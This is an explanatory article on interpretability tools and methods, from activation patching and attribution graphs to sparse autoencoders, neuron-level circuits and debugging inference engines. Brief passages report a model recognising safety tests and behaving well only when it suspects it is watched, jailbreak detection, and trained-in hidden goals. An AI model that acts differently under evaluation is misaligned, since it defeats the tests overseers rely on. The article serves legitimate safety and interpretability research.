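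The format is convenient for experiments that combine several runs. In one demonstration, Wu and colleagues took the activation at "language" from the prompt "The language of Spain is" and the activation at "Italy" from "The capital of Italy is". They inserted both into a GPT-2 run on "The capital of Spain is". "Italian" was then among the model's top five predictions.

They also reproduced a well-known experiment on where GPT-2 XL stores facts, in about 20 lines of code. They gave the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the embeddings of the first four tokens, and then restored activations at different layers and positions to see which ones brought back the right city.

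Another experiment by Wu and colleagues shows why it is worth altering activations as well as reading them. They gave Pythia-6.9B sentences such as "Sarah walked because", which the model continues with "she", and trained *probes*, small classifiers, to read the name's gender from the model's activations. The probes were 100% accurate at almost every layer and position. The researchers then trained interventions to swap only the gender information between a sentence with a male name and one with a female name, which should also swap the pronoun. These interventions succeeded at far fewer layers and positions, so there are many places where a probe can read the gender perfectly but changing it has little or no effect on the pronoun.

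Wu and colleagues acknowledge that supporting such complex interventions makes pyvene less efficient, and they leave scaling across many GPUs to future work. PyPI's *recent updates for pyvene* lists no release after version 0.1.8, from May 2025. The project's package page, *A Library for Understanding and Improving PyTorch Models via Interventions*, still described it as under active development in November 2026.

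### nnsight and NDIF

Most researchers can't run the largest open models. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. Much better open models were available by then, so the team suspected that researchers were using weaker models partly because of engineering difficulties.

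The nnsight library separates the experiment from the computer that runs the model. The developer writes ordinary Python inside a block that begins with `model.trace(...)`, but nnsight doesn't execute the lines immediately. In the 2024 design, it turns them into an *intervention graph*, which lists the activations to read, the calculations to do with them and the places to insert the results. It then carries out these steps as the model reaches each component. One three-neuron experiment takes six lines with PyTorch hooks and three with nnsight.

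Adding `remote=True` sends the graph to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US academic service that keeps large open models loaded. NDIF runs the experiment and returns only the values the developer marked for saving. Many users can share one copy of a model because their graphs don't permanently change it. Garcon, by contrast, ran whatever code a researcher supplied, so each researcher needed a separate copy.

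On a researcher's own hardware, the choice of library makes little difference to speed once the model has loaded. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed four libraries, including an older set of utilities called baukit, on activation patching (described below) with Llama-3.1-8B and a batch of 32 prompts. These timings predate TransformerLens 3.0.

| Library | Loading the model (seconds) | Patching one batch (seconds) |
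|---|---|---|
| baukit | 4.5 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 5.7 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 20.6 | 0.332 |
| nnsight | 6.0 | 0.335 |

The team suggests that TransformerLens took longer to load because it converted the weights to its standard format. NDIF avoids loading but adds a roughly constant communication delay. In the team's tests, it was faster than local execution for models with 3 billion parameters or more. Tools built for servers can be much faster than any of these. In a test by its makers, *vLLM-Lens* was 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens.

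Because nnsight delays execution, the values inside the block don't exist until the model runs. A developer therefore can't inspect them line by line, although nnsight can check the shapes of arrays in advance. The code also has to follow the order of the model's computations. NDIF can't give access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude unless their owners adopt the system, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage them to do.

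Of the three libraries, nnsight has the most recent release, version 0.8.4 of 23 November 2026. Its package page lists ready-made wrappers for Hugging Face models, image generators and the vLLM serving engine. NDIF's *The Fabric* offers researchers and educators who have a US affiliation or collaborator free remote access to hosted models. It also offers a web application for people who don't want to write code. The hosted models include several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, according to NDIF's *NNsight* page.

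### Activation patching, step by step

The most important experiment that these libraries support is *activation patching*, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run. A common test case is the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a good model continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task *indirect object identification*. To find the attention heads that matter for the answer, a developer can proceed as follows:

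1. Choose a measure. Here it is the lead of the correct answer: the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
2. Write a corrupted prompt that changes the answer but keeps the same number of tokens, so that positions correspond. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer.
3. Run the original, or clean, prompt and save every head's output. Suppose the lead is 3.0.
4. Run the corrupted prompt. Suppose the lead is −1.0, which means that the model now prefers "John".
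5. Run the corrupted prompt again, with a hook that replaces one head's output with the saved output from the clean run. Suppose the lead is now 2.0.
6. Calculate how much of the difference between the two prompts this head restored:

restored share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 75%

The developer then repeats steps 5 and 6 for the other heads. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads and this prompt has 14 tokens, so testing every head at every position takes 2,016 runs, or fewer if the developer patches all positions of a head together.

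The scores measure how well each output restores the answer, so the head in the example does not necessarily perform 75% of the computation. If an early head detects that "John" appears twice and a later head uses this information to choose "Mary", patching either one could restore 75% of the lead, and the shares would add up to 150%.

Patching also works in the opposite direction. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) put an activation from the other prompt into the clean run and measure how the output changes. This tests whether the head's normal output is necessary, while the version above tests whether it is enough to restore the answer. The results can differ, especially when several components can do the same job.

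### How patching can mislead

Some models have *backup components*, which contribute little while another component is working and more when it fails. Suppose that head A adds 2.0 to the clean lead of 3.0 and nothing in the corrupted run. If a developer puts A's corrupted output into the clean run and nothing else changes, the lead falls to 1.0. But if head B, which was inactive, responds by adding 1.5, the lead falls only to 2.5. Head A then seems to account for 0.5 of the total difference of 4, or 12.5%, although it contributed 2.0, or 50%.

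Disabling A and B together would reveal the problem, but the developer would first have to suspect B. Testing every pair of heads in the smallest GPT-2 would take 10,296 experiments, and a second backup could take over when the first is disabled. A small effect from disabling a component is therefore weak evidence that the component is unimportant.

The corrupted prompt can also hide components, because patching can only detect a component whose output differs between the two prompts. Suppose one head detects that a person's name should come next. Its output is the same whether John or Mary gives the drink, so patching it restores 0% of the lead, even if the model couldn't answer without it. To find this head, the developer would need a different corrupted prompt, such as one ending in "John took a bus to", and would have to measure the lead of "Mary" over a place instead of over "John".

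Corrupting a prompt with random noise, as in the Space Needle experiment, avoids having to choose a replacement, but the noise can produce vectors that no real text would. The model's response to them may then be poor evidence of how it normally works. Brunello and colleagues suspected a similar problem when their inserted "8" led Mistral to write an extra digit.

The percentage can also exaggerate small effects. If the lead is 3.0 in the clean run and 2.8 in the corrupted run, a change of 0.1 counts as 50%. It is safer to report the logits along with the percentages, and to repeat the experiment with several kinds of corrupted prompt.

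### Transformer Debugger

Patching scores each component, but a developer still has to work out what the component does. Two interactive debuggers released in 2024 help with this. The first, Transformer Debugger, came from OpenAI's Superalignment team. A user can ask why the model wrote token A instead of token B, or why a particular head attended to a particular token.

To explain a model's choice between two tokens, the tool finds the components that contributed to it. These can be neurons, attention heads or features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that splits activations into more recognisable parts and is covered in the next section. The tool shows an automatically generated explanation of what activates each component most strongly, and traces the connections between components. The user can also change an activation during the run and see how the model's behaviour changes,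 without writing code.

OpenAI designed the tool for small models and demonstrated it on indirect object identification in the smallest GPT-2. Its explanations are best treated as hypotheses, because they describe the inputs that activate a component most strongly, and the component may have a different role in the prompt being studied. Users can test an explanation by intervening in the model.

### LM Transparency Tool

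Meta's LM Transparency Tool draws a graph of the information flow behind a prediction. The nodes are the residual-stream vectors at each layer and position, and the edges are the attention and MLP operations that connect them. The tool works backwards from the final prediction and keeps only the edges whose estimated importance is above a threshold the user sets. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan et al., 2024) argues that this filtering matters because many heads and neurons perform their function only on certain inputs, so there is little point in studying them on others.

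Clicking on an edge shows the attention head mainly responsible for it, with the head's attention map next to a *contribution map*. Unlike attention weights, the contributions sum to the head's estimated importance at that step, so the map should show that a head attending mostly to an attention sink is unimportant. Clicking on an MLP block shows the neurons that contributed most, and the logit lens turns vectors into words.

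In one example, OPT-125m, a small Meta model, had to complete the end date of a war that began in 1732. The MLP block in layer 10 promoted numbers greater than 32, which explains why the model predicted an end date after the start date. Tufanov and colleagues suggest other uses, such as checking whether a model calculates the answer to a maths problem or recalls it.

The tool's developers describe it as 100 times faster than typical patching-based alternatives. The figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ferrando and Voita, who developed the tool's method. They compared it with automated circuit discovery, a 2023 method by Conmy and colleagues that patches the connections in a model to find the ones that matter for a task. The figure covers only the speed of finding important connections, not the rest of the work of using a debugger.

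The LM Transparency Tool runs the model once and estimates each component's importance from the recorded activations, whereas patching needs a new run for every element tested. The tool also doesn't need a corrupted prompt, so it can include components that would do the same thing in both the original and corrupted prompts. But an estimate of how much a component contributed doesn't show what would happen without it, since later layers might compensate for its absence or not use its output. A sensible approach is to use the tool's graph to choose a few components and then patch those.

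Tufanov and colleagues tested their tool on models with up to 30 billion parameters, and it may not work on larger ones that need several machines. It records activations with TransformerLens, so users had to write the connecting code themselves for models that TransformerLens didn't support.

### AI agents that use these tools

Working out what dozens of heads do is slow, so researchers have begun giving this work to AI agents. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. They gave it the logit lens, activation patching and attention maps, implemented with TransformerLens, and asked it to explain *circuits*, sets of components that together perform a task. The attention maps hid the attention sink and rescaled the other weights, although this can cause distortion.

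For each component, the agent looked at results, proposed three to five hypotheses, designed new experiments and repeated the process until it reached a conclusion. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. It then grouped the components that seemed to do the same job. The team tested the agent on six circuits that human researchers had already described, ranging from 8 heads in a small GPT-2 to 64 heads in LLaMA-7B. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones.

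The agent's explanations often matched the human ones, though rarely perfectly. A much simpler "one-shot" system, in which Claude wrote its explanation in a single step from a fixed set of results, did about as well. Designing its own experiments did not consistently improve the agent's scores, but Haklay and colleagues argue that scores based only on final answers don't reflect the agent's more careful testing of its ideas.

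The team then asked Claude what it knew about the indirect object identification circuit, without giving it any results. It listed specific heads and their published roles from memory. For another task, tracking which object is in which box, it guessed an explanation similar to the published one. This was easy to miss during the main test, because Claude didn't say it recognised the task, mostly used different terms from the original paper and still made mistakes.

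To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled data into the experimental results. Performance fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so Claude was not relying on memory alone. Performance barely fell with less scrambling, either because Claude remembered the answer or because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

The published explanations weren't always reliable either. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reasonably disagreed with the published label would have lost marks.

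They therefore proposed a test that needs no human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. For every pair of heads in a circuit, they swapped first the weights that determine where a head attends, then those that determine what it copies. They used the changes in output to score how well each system had grouped the heads. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are more interchangeable with others in their group than with heads in other groups.

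| Task | Random groups | Human researchers' groups | Agent (average) | One-shot system (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every task but usually fell short of the human researchers, most clearly on the 64-head circuit. Results also varied between runs, and the agent's best grouping for acronyms scored 0.30, well above the human grouping. A developer could use the test to choose the best of several runs on a circuit that nobody has studied. However, the test only checks whether the right heads are grouped together, so the agent could pass it and still be wrong about what those heads do.

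## Tracing a prediction through learned features, 2023–2026

Patching can show that an MLP block matters for an answer, but one block has many unrelated functions across different texts. To find out what it did for a particular prompt, a developer has to examine smaller parts. By 2023 many researchers had given up on single neurons, the obvious choice, and were training separate networks to find units that were easier to interpret, called *features*, though several teams went back to neurons in 2026.

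### Why neurons looked unreadable

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two discouraging results from 2023. Anthropic's researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model for readability, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

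The usual explanation was *superposition*, a hypothesis summarised in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). Under this hypothesis, a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a direction that spans many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). If only A is present, the neurons' activations are 1 and 0. The dot product of these activations with each direction is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so a later layer that ignores negative scores detects only A. But the first neuron's activation changes with all three concepts, so a person looking at that neuron alone would struggle to see a pattern. The scheme also works only if few concepts are present at once, because the three vectors cancel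 out when all are present.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that researchers train on a model's recorded activations to recover the separate concepts. It converts each activation x into a longer list of feature activations f, and then uses f to rebuild x:

f = ReLU(W_enc · (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b and c are learned offsets. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In its basic form, the training loss is

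loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers keep every column of W_dec at length 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging W_dec.

Suppose x is (3, 4), the offset b is zero and λ is 0.1. The SAE could reconstruct x exactly from two features along the axes, with activations of 3 and 4, for a loss of 0.7. It could also use a single feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) with an activation of 5, for a loss of 0.5. If this combination is common enough, training will favour the single feature. Lowering its activation to 4.95 reduces the loss to 0.4975, so the penalty also favours a slightly inaccurate reconstruction.

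The SAE learns its features without labels. People or language models label them afterwards, mostly by looking at the texts that activate them.

The inaccuracies can make a model's predictions much worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into one layer made a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. Neel Nanda pointed out in a reply that this conversion into compute is rough because the right curve relating compute to performance is hard to find.

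### How an attribution graph is made

An SAE shows which features are active at one layer but not how those features produce others at later layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) connected features into an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps from the prompt to one output token. They worked with a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They began by training a substitute for the MLP blocks. A *transcoder* resembles an SAE, but it predicts a block's output from its input instead of copying an activation, so it can take the block's place. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

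a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) · x(l))

ŷ(l) = sum over k ≤ l of W_dec(k→l) · a(k)

Here x(l) is the residual-stream vector at layer l, a(l) holds the feature activations, and ŷ(l) is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The loss again combines reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty:

loss = Σ ‖ŷ(l) − y(l)‖² + λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i)

The first sum runs over layers and the second over all features in all layers. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty roughly counts the active features.

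The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the small model and 30 million for Haiku. When transcoders replaced every MLP block in the small model, its top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The team chose prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, excluding the easiest ones.

For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues correct this substitute model by adding an error term to each layer, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. These corrections make the substitute give exactly the same output as the original model, so the match isn't evidence that both work in the same way.

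Freezing makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple multiplication:

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source feature, and w(s→t) is a fixed weight for that prompt, summed over all the direct routes from s to t through the residual stream and attention heads. Adding up the incoming effects gives the target's value before the threshold. If one source contributes 1.6 and another −0.5, the total is 1.1, and a target with a threshold of 1 becomes active.

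Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, or *edges*. The final step is to prune the graph to the features and edges with the most direct or indirect influence on the output. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges may remain, so researchers explore them in an interactive viewer and group similar features by hand.

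### A graph for an invented acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave the small model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it correctly completed with "DAG". The graph for this token starts at the words that supply the letters. Three features at "Digital" respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so the team grouped them. "Analytics" and "Group" have similar groups.

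Attention heads carry this information to the last position in the prompt, where further features promote tokens with the right letter in the right place. The path from "Analytics" runs through features for "A in second place", "starts with DA" and "DAG", all in layer 13 or later. Other features represent the fact that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the N is already there. Each word also has a direct edge to the output that passes through attention heads but no further MLP features.

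The team tested the graph in the original model by reversing the sign of each group's activations. Reversing "Digital" or "Analytics" suppressed the "starts with DA" features, as the graph predicts. But these tests also kept the attention weights frozen, so they could not show whether an edit would have changed where the heads attended.

An addition problem, "36+59=", gave a less clear result. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for this problem has one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then give 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91.

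### What the graphs leave out

Error terms have no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one stops there. The graph also shows what information the attention heads moved but not why they attended to those positions. In the graph for the acronym example, "National" has almost no influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main role was to direct attention, which the method cannot trace. If a model fails because it attends to the wrong part of a prompt, the graph will not show the cause.

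A graph describes only one token of one prompt. The team also looked for general connections by calculating the fixed weights between features directly. Many of the largest weights linked concepts with no clear relationship, including some that are never active together and so never affect each other. Adjusting for how often features are active together removed many of these links but also gave great importance to some that had been tiny.

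In a companion paper on Haiku, Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are a favourable selection. Anthropic estimated at the time that understanding a graph took a person a few hours, even for a prompt of tens of words.

Outsiders have been able to make their own graphs since May 2025, when participants in Anthropic's Fellows programme released an open-source library for popular open models. Decode Research added the graphs to its website, Neuronpedia. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), visitors can enter a prompt, then explore, annotate and share its graph. The tools also let researchers change a feature's activation and see how the output changes. The first demonstrations examined how Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b reason in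 multiple steps and handle several languages. Someone has to train transcoders for each model first, and outsiders still can't use the tools on closed models such as Claude.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

Anyone who typed an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia could see that many of the active features didn't match their explanations neatly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, tested whether SAEs were useful anyway, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in 2025.

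Researchers trained probes to detect harmful requests from the activations of the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 9B. A dense linear probe gives a weight to every number in the residual-stream vector, while a sparse SAE probe uses only one or a few SAE features. The researchers expected the sparse probe to work better on unfamiliar text, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

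The training set had 4,046 examples, and the main test set had 3,850 examples from other sources. Some harmful requests included a *jailbreak*, text designed to get past a model's refusals, and the test used jailbreaks absent from training. The team also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as one that quotes a dangerous request and asks only for its words in capital letters.

Dense probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training set. About 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the dense probe on the unfamiliar examples. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A dense probe also did worse when given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original vector, which suggests the SAE had discarded relevant information.

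The SAE features did help the team find a fault in the training data, where harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which may have kept the dense probe from learning them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but think they could have found the problem without SAEs. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by another team, describes a similar experience in which promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when the researchers tried hard to find a strong conventional method.

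Smith and colleagues could not tell whether Gemma had no single concept of harmful intent or the SAE had failed to find one. They gave SAE research a lower priority but still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring mysterious failures.

### The pragmatic turn and its critics

The team announced a broader change of strategy in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It would stop trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely and instead work on practical safety problems, try simple methods first and measure progress on *proxy tasks*, which are tests on current models that stand in for problems expected in future ones.

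The team was disappointed with progress on complete reverse engineering, including its own. SAE approximation errors showed no sign of going away, and backup components made it hard to get clean results from interventions. Models had begun to write long chains of reasoning and use tools, which made their behaviour much harder to explain. They had also started to show behaviour worth studying for safety, such as recognising that they were being tested.

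The DeepMind team's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a *steering vector*, a direction in activation space associated with being tested, while the model ran, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who leads the DeepMind team, used the same case to argue that researchers can do useful safety work without completely understanding a model.

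DeepMind's researchers did not rule out complete reverse engineering, but they wanted to judge it by its results on practical tasks. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Others replied that most progress comes in small steps and that researchers can reduce risk substantially without understanding intelligence from first principles. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, argues that interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of opening up a model and then compete with methods that don't require it. On this view, the research that survives is whatever beats those methods, which may not be what produces understanding.

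Safety is another argument for seeking a full explanation. A probe needs examples of what it should detect, and nobody can supply examples of a danger they haven't thought of. DeepMind's team partly agrees, since it considers SAEs a powerful way to discover things researchers weren't looking for, such as a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. The disagreement is mostly about whether a full explanation is achievable.

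Anthropic was still working with SAEs in June 2026. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool but notes that a single transcript can contain thousands or even millions of active features. To address this, it proposes an SAE that works with averages over a whole conversational turn instead of individual tokens.

### The return to neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features took their neuron values from the wrong place. Those comparisons used the output of the MLP block, after its second matrix had mixed the neurons' activations together. Arora and colleagues used the activations before this step.

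They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, for example on whether "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have" or "has". They estimated how much each neuron contributed, kept the top ones and set all the others to their average activations. They then measured how much of the model's behaviour survived:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the correct verb's lead in the logits, and "nothing" means every neuron is set to its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. A second test sets the circuit's own neurons to their averages and leaves the rest running, which should bring the score close to 0.

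Circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs, but somewhat larger than those built from SAE features. RelP, a better way of estimating contributions, closed this gap. It freezes attention and other non-linear steps, much as attribution graphs do. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect scores on both tests. The model has about 459,000 neurons, and the method counts each one separately at every token position. Unlike SAEs and transcoders, neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

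Arora and colleagues then repeated one of Anthropic's best-known case studies, in which a model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, they found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic had found the same categories in a different model, using learned features. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the top answer in the expected way. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

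These circuits are still hard to read in full. The team chose the 23 neurons by hand, partly because their descriptions made sense, and left 234 unexplained. In the grammar task, keeping faithfulness above 80% required about 100,000 edges between neurons. The method also doesn't explain why attention heads attend where they do.

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) showed, with similar questions on Gemma-3-4B, that a readable concept can also be essential at one position and irrelevant at another. The state or country was readable at the city's name and at the position where the model answers. Replacing it at the city's name redirected the answer in 92–98% of cases, but the model did not use the copy at the answer position.

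### Three objections to neurons

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, tested three common objections to using neurons for interpretability as part of Anthropic's Fellows programme. To test the first, that one neuron responds to many unrelated inputs, they looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream, which is always a multiple of the same vector. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel author John, and it promotes "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

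They used the Jacobian lens, a successor to the logit lens, to translate the neurons' contributions into words, so this figure depends on what the lens can show. Zahedi and colleagues found that in Gemma's earlier layers, the lens often fails to show words with several meanings.

Another objection is that concepts are represented differently from layer to layer. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. This seems to conflict with the tuned lens research, which found that residual-stream vectors follow less similar patterns the further apart two layers are. But individual contributions could keep their meaning while their mixture changes.

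The last objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree, since they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire reached similar conclusions with a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in each pass, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Using a description alone, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The comparison passages were random text, which made the task easier than if they had been closely related. The researchers also found some neurons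 that really are polysemantic.

Cammarata, who helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, now thinks the researchers misread it. The circuit seemed to store a car concept among unrelated dog neurons, but no later neuron uses that combination. Cammarata has also made a preliminary estimate for another model, Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By that estimate, about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. Cammarata argues that apparently unrelated jobs often develop from one another during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

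Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons for practical safety tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and found that most of the unlearning methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

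## Finding faults in inference software, 2025–2026

A model with correct weights can still give bad answers if the software running it has a bug. Looking for such bugs is the most common engineering use of recorded activations, and it doesn't require interpreting them. A developer runs the same tokens through a trusted implementation and a suspect one, then compares the activations component by component to find the first place where they differ by more than rounding error.

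These mistakes often produce no warning. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 resolved reports of *silent errors*, where the engine kept producing output but the output got worse. The reports came from vLLM and SGLang, another popular serving engine. About half of the errors came from the code that defines the model or from *kernels*, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic. Another 31% came from other parts of the engine, and 19% came from limited numerical precision alone.

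One silent error in vLLM cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a common-sense test by nearly 30%. Some of Gemma 3's layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, but vLLM applied that window to every layer. The answers still looked plausible, and developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations. In a word problem about a sandwich order, the faulty version correctly worked out costs of $15, $3 and $2, then added them up as 15 + 15 + 15.

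### Comparing two implementations

Both implementations have to process the same tokens. If each generates its own output, the first token that differs changes the input for every later one, so developers feed both the same text, a method called *teacher forcing*. The position of the first difference helps locate the fault, according to AWS's *Debugging accuracy issues*, a guide to running vLLM on Amazon's AI chips. If the first generated token is wrong, the fault is in prefill, perhaps in how the software loaded the weights. If the first token is right and later ones are wrong, the fault is in decode, perhaps in the key-value cache.

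The simplest measure of the difference between two activations is the relative error:

e = ‖x_T − x_R‖ / ‖x_R‖

Here x_T is the suspect (target) vector, x_R is the reference vector, and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. If the reference is (3, 4) and the target is (3, 4.1), the relative error is 0.1/5, or 2%. Whether 2% is too much depends on the component and the number format, because rounding errors build up through the layers. Gu and colleagues therefore run the reference twice, once in the same low precision as the target and once in full precision:

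R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε)

X_T is the target's output, X_R is the reference's low-precision output, and Y_R is its full-precision output. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. A ratio near 1 means the target differs from the full-precision result by about as much as rounding alone would cause.

In this invented example, both errors are percentages of the length of Y_R:

| Component, in order | Reference's rounding error | Target's error | Ratio |
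|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 attention | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0 |
| Layer 1 MLP | 0.4% | 2.4% | 6.0 |
| Layer 2 attention | 0.5% | 0.55% | 1.1 |
| Layer 2 MLP | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.0 |
| Layer 3 attention | 1.0% | 9.0% | 9.0 |
| Layer 3 MLP | 1.2% | 9.6% | 8.0 |
| Layer 4 attention | 1.5% | 12.0% | 8.0 |

The most likely source of the fault is the attention in layer 3, where the ratio rises and stays high. The jump in layer 1 probably comes from a mistake in the comparison, such as matching numbers in the wrong order. A real fault there would have entered the residual stream and affected the later layers too.

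Gu and colleagues treat ratios above 1.5 as suspicious. When they checked three correctly implemented models, at least 99% of the components scored 1.41 or less in every test. Components with known faults scored between 3.1 and 1,094. Some examples:

| Model and engine | Symptom | Cause | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, SGLang | Garbage output | Wrong attention window size | 3.1 |
| ERNIE 4.5, vLLM | Lower accuracy | Wrong number format in a gate | 9.5 |
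| Gemma 3, vLLM | Lower accuracy | Attention window applied to every layer | 17.0 |
| Qwen 3 Reranker, vLLM | Lower accuracy when split across GPUs | Final scoring layer split wrongly | 1,093.8 |

Most of the work is finding which activations correspond. vLLM computes queries, keys and values in one step, while Hugging Face's version uses three, so a developer has to join the three outputs before comparing them with vLLM's. Components with the same name can also do different things. `RotaryEmbedding` calculates position information in Hugging Face's code, but in vLLM it applies that information to the queries and keys.

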